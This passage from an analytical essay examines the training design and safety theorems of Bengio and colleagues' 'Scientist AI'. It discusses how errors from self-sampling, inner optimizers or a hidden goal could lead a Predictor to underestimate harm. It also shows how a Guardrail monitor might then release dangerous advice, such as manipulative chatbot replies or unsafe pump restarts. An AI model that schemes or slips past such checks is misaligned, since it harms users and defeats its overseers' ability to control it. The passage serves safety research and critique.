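For standard models and a fixed β, these bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero. The number of rounds needed depends on how much we can learn about other options by measuring one. If the options' scores are unrelated, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, which is impractical for 10^13 peptides. If the score is a weighted sum of d known features, the bound grows roughly with d², a factor of about 400 for 20 features. A chemist who uses this second bound relies on the true score having that form.

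Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh assume that the learner can sample exactly from whatever score it chooses, and they report no experiments. An amortized sampler adds its own errors. It might never propose the new molecule, even when the molecule's score is set to the top of the interval, and then no measurement would correct that score. The theory also assumes that measuring doesn't change the true scores. This assumption is reasonable for molecules but less so for human ratings, since people's tastes may change with what they are shown.

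### The Explainer and the Predictor

Scientist AI has a learned score of another kind. For the pump, a program multiplied a prior by a likelihood. No program can do that for an arbitrary English statement and a vast dataset, so the Predictor has to estimate the probabilities. The Explainer, the system's amortized sampler, proposes which unobserved statements to consider, and the Predictor supplies their truth values. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth. During training, the Explainer selects the statements on which the Predictor is trained. In use, the system can average the Predictor's answers over several sets of statements that the Explainer proposes.

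Dividing the work this way limits what the Explainer can distort. Suppose someone asks whether a new filter would restart the pump. The probability that it would is 0.9 if the filter is blocked, 0.1 if the motor is worn and 0.05 if the power has failed. If the posterior probabilities of these causes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the right answer is 0.575. A Predictor that equalled the posterior would give that answer from any statement.

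| Statement proposed | Probability that it is true | Answer if true | Answer if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is blocked | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.575 |
| The motor is worn | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.779 | 0.575 |
| The power has failed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.633 | 0.575 |

A sampler that never proposes the blocked filter leaves it out of the posterior, but if an Explainer always omits the filter, the filter's probability is still included in the "if false" answers for the motor and the power supply, so the correct answer doesn't change.

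An imperfect Predictor does depend on the Explainer. Suppose it fails to account for the filter when told that the motor is fine, and outputs 0.4 instead of 0.779. Averaging its predictions over the motor's possible states then gives 0.31, while averaging over the filter's still gives 0.575. An objective that penalizes inconsistency could detect this mismatch, but only if the Explainer proposes both statements.

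Consistency isn't enough to determine the answer, either. The Predictor could make both averages 0.31 by lowering its probability of a blocked filter from 60 to 27 per cent, but it would then be consistent and wrong. Ruling this out requires the sensor readings and the prior. In a GFlowNet, every chain of learned flows ends at a finished object with a known R, whereas here the external constraints are the prior and the records in the dataset.

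Most of those records say only that somebody made a claim. Suppose a technician wrote that the filter was blocked. Two accounts of the note give it the same probability:

| Probability of a blocked filter before the note | Chance of the note if blocked | Chance of the note if clear | Probability of the note | Probability of a blocked filter after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
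| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

In the second account, the technician writes the same thing whatever the state of the filter. The note doesn't show which account is right, so the Predictor has to learn that from the prior and other records, such as cases where someone opened the pump and looked. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the truth of any claim that a record reports. This rule guarantees some visits that a learned proposer might otherwise drop, but it doesn't ensure that the Explainer will propose reasons nobody has claimed.

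The Explainer and Predictor resemble the sampler and model in variational EM, and a careless objective would introduce the same bias. If developers trained the Predictor to maximize an ELBO with a limited Explainer, it could favour theories of the world that the Explainer can easily explain, as with the unrelated switches. Such an objective would violate the requirement that the posterior P_n be the unique minimizer. Bengio and colleagues state that requirement but give no concrete loss that meets it, and their accuracy results assume that training converges to P_n.

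Variational EM estimates a single value for the share of valves that leak, and its E-step target is the posterior under the current estimate, so the target changes as the estimate does. In the Scientist AI target, the share is another unknown with its own prior. The correct joint probability of each possible share and set of leaking valves therefore depends only on the prior and the data, and it stays fixed while the Predictor's estimates of it change throughout training.

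### What the fixed dataset and the stop-gradient secure

Fixing the dataset stops the system from treating its own guesses as evidence. Suppose the Predictor should sample "the filter is blocked" as true 60 per cent of the time during training. If the program saved each sample as a measurement, then in 60 per cent of runs the Predictor would become certain that the filter is blocked, and in the rest it would become certain that the filter is clear. The design counts only direct measurements, executed computations and proofs as factual records, and keeps sampled truth values as guesses about unobserved statements.

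The stop-gradient keeps errors on future questions from changing beliefs about the past, but it doesn't make those beliefs correct. If a Predictor wrongly gives the filter 27 per cent, all its forecasts about repairs will use that number, and the stop-gradient will hold it constant while the forecasts adapt to it.

A stop-gradient also doesn't separate beliefs that share parameters. If one network answers questions about both past and future, an update that improves a forecast can also change the network's beliefs about the past. The loss on past records can counteract this, but a network with limited capacity may have to compromise between the two. Bengio and colleagues allow other ways to keep losses on future questions from selecting explanations for their downstream effects, and using separate weights might be one.

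In training, learning signals also pass from the records into the Predictor's beliefs about unobserved statements. This is deliberate, because otherwise little in training would push the Predictor to learn whether people's claims are true. The Predictor therefore learns its beliefs about the past partly from its own estimates.

### Letting the system look things up

A system that can search, run code or query a database may answer better, but its choice of what to look up then affects what it learns. Bengio and colleagues permit a tool call only if it reduces the Predictor's error on the current query, its result enters the Predictor only as information to condition on, and it does not train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. Newly found documents must first go through the process that labels claims as claims. If a learned component picks the calls, its measure of success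 should be improvement in the training objective J, not any effect in the world.

In the pump example, such a component could get credit for finding a manual that corrects the Predictor's answer about the filter. Persuading the owners to replace every filter could not earn it credit, even if that made the pumps easier to predict, because J compares answers with a posterior based on the fixed dataset.

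Applying the rule takes care because a search result becomes part of the context, which slightly changes the question the Predictor is answering. If developers scored the component by its average error on the resulting questions, it could do well by steering towards contexts that the Predictor already handles. Scoring it on the original question, or on a set of questions chosen in advance, would remove that advantage. Developers would also have to estimate the improvement, since P_n is intractable.

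A call that scores well on J can still cause harm. A laboratory test, for example, could improve an answer but release something toxic, so the ordinary code around the Predictor would have to check for such effects. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of agents with tools to future work. They warn that training the Predictor itself on live interaction, with feedback from the results, would reintroduce the selection for consequences that they want to exclude.

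The table sets these cases beside the original pump problem.

| Case | What is fixed | What moves | Does the outside world enter the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump with a computable R | R, Z and the posterior | The sampler and its visits | No |
| Variational EM and GFlowNet-EM | The data | The sampler, the model and therefore R | No, the data were collected beforehand |
| Score refitted to measurements | The true scores, if measuring doesn't change them | The record of results, the fitted score and the sampler | Yes, it answers the queries that the sampler chooses |
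| Explainer and Predictor in one training run | The prior, the dataset and therefore P_n | The Predictor's estimates and the Explainer's proposals | No, if the requirements hold |
| Tool calls | P_n's answer for each given context | The context, and any component that picks the calls | Yes, through results used as context |
| A later training run | The prior | The dataset and therefore the posterior | Yes, through newly recorded outcomes |

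## Could errors from self-sampling add up to a hidden preference over outcomes?

No real Predictor will match the posterior exactly, so the safety of Scientist AI depends on which errors remain after training. Scattered errors might do limited damage, but a Predictor that underestimated one kind of harm across thousands of queries could help to cause it as reliably as a system that aimed to cause it. Bengio and colleagues treat that reliability as the visible sign of intention, because unaimed behaviour would almost never keep producing such an outcome. They argue that training is very unlikely to yield such a Predictor. Their argument compares Predictors with the same loss, so self-chosen training points matter if they change which errors remain at a given loss.

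### What makes a predictor dangerous

The designers first specify a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer, a check called the Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H with the answer released and with it withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H by α or more, the system withholds it. (The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)].)

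A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this check would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior P_n, so the definition misses any hazard that P_n underestimates.

Even the exact posterior could exceed the limit. If α is 0.1, the Guardrail would pass 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.09. If their effects add up, the odds rise about 8,100-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the exact posterior stays within A_safe over a whole deployment.

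Under that assumption, a dangerous Predictor must differ from the posterior, but its loss doesn't show where it differs. Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted queries, and the loss is the average squared error. Five of the queries ask how much an answer would raise the log-odds of H. The correct value for each is 2, and α is 1. Both Predictors in the table have a loss of 0.1 and give values that are too low on the harm queries.

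| Location of the errors | Squared error on each harm query | Estimated rise in log-odds | Guardrail's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all 100 queries | 0.1 | 1.68 | Withhold |
| Only on the five harm queries | 2.0 | 0.59 | Release |

### Loss bands and enrichment

Bengio and colleagues divide all possible Predictors into narrow loss bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same loss. Some fraction of the randomly initialized Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may raise these fractions. The enrichment factor, C_bad, is a limit on how much: at every training step, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its initial value. Theorem 5.26 then states that at any step

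probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof averages over bands. In each band, the initial dangerous fraction is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so the fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it can't exceed that limit either. Here is an invented example with two bands.

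| Loss band | Share of trained Predictors | Dangerous fraction at initialization | Dangerous fraction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Low | 80% | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |

R_shell is 0.0001 and C_bad is 5, so the bound is 0.0005. The true probability is 0.000064. The bound is loose because it multiplies the highest initial fraction, from one band, by the highest enrichment, from the other.

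The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training can't reach any set of Predictors that had zero probability at initialization. These assumptions don't guarantee that the bound is small. If R_shell were one in a million, a C_bad of a million would satisfy the theorem even if every trained Predictor were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both numbers should be small, but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

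In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the guarantee as protection from anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do, barring incredibly bad luck. This makes the low-loss bands sound safer than the theorem does, because the comparison there is with random networks that, by a very unlikely chance, already predict as well as the trained one. Such networks would be very capable, so the incompetence of ordinary random networks is little evidence of how many of these capable ones would be dangerous.

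### Ten thousand errors, or one

To show why R_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that serves as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Causing it would probably take a long period of gradual influence, in which the Guardrail wrongly approved reply after reply. They suppose 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

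0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They call the 1 per cent illustrative and warn that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors with the whole pattern, however the errors are related. A network uses the same parameters for every conversation, so an error on one manipulative reply may recur on thousands of similar ones. The next table keeps the 1 per cent figure and varies the number of errors that are effectively independent.

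| Independent errors | Fraction of Predictors that make them all |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^−20,000 |
| 100 | 10^−200 |
| 5 | 10^−10 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Self-sampling is a likely source of shared errors. If the Explainer rarely proposed slow manipulation during training, the Predictor might underestimate it in all 100 users' conversations.

Bengio and colleagues allow for such links in a more detailed bound, which uses the effective number of independent harm-relevant errors, m. In its simplest case, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, m of which affect H. The m dimensions contain an average share m/d of the total squared error. For a larger share v, the probability that they contain at least v is at most

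exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − m/d))])

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, the average share is 1 per cent.

| Share of squared error needed for harm | Bound on the fraction of Predictors |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 4 × 10^−32 |
| 50% | 3 × 10^−351 |

Dangerous Predictors are therefore extremely rare in this model if harm requires a large share of the error to fall in a few dimensions. The model assumes errors are equally likely in every direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which large changes to the Predictor barely change its loss. The choice of training queries helps determine which directions are flat, because an error on a query that almost never appears in training adds almost nothing to the loss.

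### How much weight harm queries get

Requirement 5.17 is meant to keep harm queries from being neglected. It defines the objective J as the average loss over queries drawn from a distribution π, and sets two conditions. Queries about harm must have a total weight of at least τ_s, a positive number that the designers choose. And π must give a query the same weight after any consequence shuffle σ, the kind of relabelling of future events used to define consequence-invariance:

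π(x, y) = π(σx, σy)

The minimum weight limits the errors. Losses can't be negative, so harm queries can't contribute more than the whole of J, and

average loss on harm queries ≤ J/τ_s

If J is 0.01 and τ_s is 0.05, the average loss on harm queries is at most 0.2. If τ_s were one in a million, the limit would be 10,000, which is too high to be useful. The limit of 0.2 also applies only to the average, so if one in 10,000 of the sampled harm queries concerned slow manipulation, the loss on those could be as high as 2,000.

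The two conditions can also conflict, although Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this. More symmetries strengthen the protection against steering, but they also leave a smaller share of training for checking the harm queries. Suppose that relabelling the harm queries gives k sets, including the original, with no queries in common. Symmetry gives every set the same weight, so τ_s can't exceed 1/k. With 1,000 such sets, at most 0.1 per cent of training could go to the harm that the designers care about.

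### When the predictor chooses the queries

Requirement 5.17 describes a fixed distribution. If the Explainer and Predictor help choose the queries, the distribution depends on what they have learned so far. At a given moment, they may be checking "heads" more often than "tails" for tomorrow's coin, which breaks the symmetry of π. But the objective can still be invariant. Bengio and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from an extension of their definitions.

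Let π_Q be the distribution of queries when the predictor is Q. Let ℓ be the loss on one query, which depends only on the predictor's answer and the correct one. Suppose the visiting rule treats relabelled futures alike, so that relabelling the predictor relabels its visits in the same way:

π_σQ(x, y) = π_Q(σx, σy)

The loss of the relabelled predictor is then

J(σQ) = Σ π_σQ(x, y) ℓ(Q(σy | σx), P_n(y | x))

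= Σ π_Q(σx, σy) ℓ(Q(σy | σx), P_n(σy | σx))

= J(Q)

The second line uses the visiting rule and the invariance of the posterior. The third line holds if relabelling a permitted query always gives another permitted query, because the sum then includes the same queries in a different order.

Suppose an early, inconsistent predictor gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 and "tails" 0.4. Both should be 0.5, so the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01. A second predictor swaps these probabilities, giving "heads" 0.4 and "tails" 0.7.

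| Visiting rule | Predictor's loss | Mirror image's loss |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the predictor's own answers | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| The same, with the weight on "heads" doubled | 0.033 | 0.024 |

The rule in the top row is asymmetric for each predictor but favours neither over the other. Doubling the weight on "heads" makes the objective favour the mirror image, although the two predictors are equally accurate. An exploration bonus for large errors or unfamiliar queries preserves invariance if the program calculates it the same way for both labels, but a bonus for particular outcomes, such as futures in which a certain company prospers, breaks that invariance.

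*The Scientist AI*, an overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), says that a classifier has a preference if its designers artificially double the weight on one class. In a classifier trained on recorded outcomes, doubling the weight on heads would change the target, so the learned probability of heads for a fair coin would be two-thirds. In the query example, the target stays at 0.5 and the exact posterior still has zero loss. The bonus changes only how the objective ranks imperfect predictors and which errors training corrects fastest.

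Bengio and colleagues also require each training step to be invariant, and write that Requirement 5.17 would ensure this automatically. That claim seems too strong for a neural network, whose parameters may represent "heads" and "tails" differently. A gradient step could then correct one faster than the other even when the objective is symmetric between them. And if the Explainer has its own parameters or a replay buffer, relabelling a run must include relabelling those too.

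### Accidents that symmetry allows

A symmetric rule can still produce a lopsided system, as with the two switches. Invariance makes opposite errors equally likely across many runs, but the errors in the one run that a developer deploys can still favor one direction.

Harm and its absence usually aren't symmetric, either, so invariance doesn't require training to treat them alike. Suppose restarting the pump has a 20 per cent chance of starting a fire if the cause was a power fault. Otherwise the chance is 0.1 per cent, the same as if the pump stays off. If the correct posterior probability of a power fault is 10 per cent, advice to restart the pump raises the risk of fire from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent, an increase of 3.1 in log-odds.

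Suppose that the Explainer rarely proposed power faults during training, and the Predictor learned to ignore them. The Predictor would then estimate that restarting adds no risk. With an α of 1, the Guardrail would withhold the advice under the correct estimate but release it under the wrong one. If the owners of 1,000 such pumps followed the advice, the expected number of fires would be about 21 instead of one.

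The harm comes from an accidental correlation between what the Explainer neglects and what is dangerous. Such correlations seem plausible for unfamiliar hazards, because the training data may contain few examples that would lead the Explainer to propose them. The training process did not reward fires, and the harm does not require a visiting rule that favours them.

Bengio and colleagues account for correlations of this kind with an enrichment term, which measures how much a feature that affects training, such as gradient size, can raise the probability that a Predictor in a given band is dangerous. They say that invariance doesn't make this term zero, but they expect the term to depend on m, the number of independent harmful errors, rather than on the much larger d. When a Predictor influences its own training queries, its choice of queries becomes another such feature. If that choice predicts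 which hazards the Predictor underestimates, the enrichment could be large even under a symmetric rule.

### Can a goal arise without a reward?

A network could learn goals even without an explicit signal. Training might favour an internal process that pursues a goal because that process also predicts the data well. Researchers call such a process an inner optimizer. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network has no coherent goals and that the ideal scientist it is trained towards has none either. They acknowledge that it is difficult to ensure the network doesn't acquire any during training.

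Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies regardless of where the harmful errors come from. An inner optimizer would still have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, the objective would penalize those errors, and few Predictors at any given loss would have the required pattern of errors. They also expect the Explainer to make goals harder to hide, because its reasons must be in ordinary language and the Predictor checks the probability of each one. They concede that a network could contain beliefs that can't be expressed this way.

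This reply depends heavily on coordinated errors being rare. An inner optimizer is a single mechanism that could coordinate all 10,000 errors, so multiplying 10,000 small probabilities would badly underestimate the risk. The risk depends on how often such mechanisms occur among accurate networks, which nobody knows. Removing rewards for consequences should still help, since those rewards push training directly towards goal-seeking. But if a Predictor trained without them needed much more training to reach the same ability, the extra training could offset some of the benefit.

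LawZero concludes in *The Case for Scientist AI* that its training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it bounds a probability by the product of two unknown numbers. The essay also says the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

Others doubt that anyone could check the conditions for such guarantees. An earlier theorem by Bengio and collaborators bounds the probability of harm, provided that the system's hypotheses include the true theory of the world. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note, argues that verifying this condition is as hard as the safety problem the theorem was meant to solve. Measuring C_bad directly raises a similar problem, because it would require finding out how often training produces dangerous Predictors. The arguments from symmetry and geometry are meant to avoid this circularity,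 but they need evidence from real networks.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If training converges to the posterior, and the exact posterior is safe behind the Guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not apply to a Predictor deployed before training converges, and a self-sampled run with poor coverage may never converge.

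Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch and would not hold if an existing model were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning would start from a capable model that might already have goals, so there would be less reason to expect the theorem's R_shell to be small. In the same interview, Bengio listed random noise in the training updates among the properties that help secure the guarantees. But according to the paper, the effect of added noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and empirical study.

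### A test at matched loss

Researchers could test for harmful effects of self-sampling in a toy world small enough to compute P_n exactly. They would train many Predictors from the same set of random starting networks and vary only the visiting rule:

- a fixed, symmetric distribution of queries;
- the Explainer's own proposals;
- a mixture of the two;
- the Explainer's proposals with a bonus for large errors;
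- the Explainer's proposals with a bonus for one outcome, which should break the symmetry and so show whether the test can detect a bias.

They would then score every saved Predictor on the same fixed queries and compare only Predictors with nearly equal losses. Otherwise, a rule that just trained faster would appear safer because it left fewer errors of every kind. Within each group, they would record how often the Predictors underestimate harm, whether those errors occur together, and how often the Guardrail releases answers that it should withhold.

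If the toy harm follows from heads, the researchers should also measure errors on an equivalent harm that follows from tails. Under an invariant process, with starting networks that favour neither side, the two kinds of error should be equally common across many runs. The researchers should also compare the harm queries with other groups of queries of similar size and difficulty. If errors are more common on the harm queries, the visiting rule may be increasing harmful errors even though it is symmetric.

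Training many Predictors and counting the dangerous ones could not confirm a figure like 10^−20,000. Finding none in 1,000 independent runs would only rule out a rate above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A more informative experiment would start with harms that require one or two errors, then move to harms that require more. If each error has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and the errors are independent, the rate of harm should fall a hundredfold with each additional error required. If the rate levelled off instead, the errors would probably have a common cause.

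Bengio and colleagues propose related tests but report no results. They suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They also suggest testing whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state can predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. Atanackovic and Bengio's graph experiments compared visiting rules, but they measured how well the samplers fitted the target, not harmful errors at equal loss.

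Some of the experiments that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Others would fine-tune a larger model on the new objective and track deception during the process. These experiments could show whether the whole approach improves honesty, but they couldn't isolate the effect of self-chosen queries because they would change the objective and the data format together.
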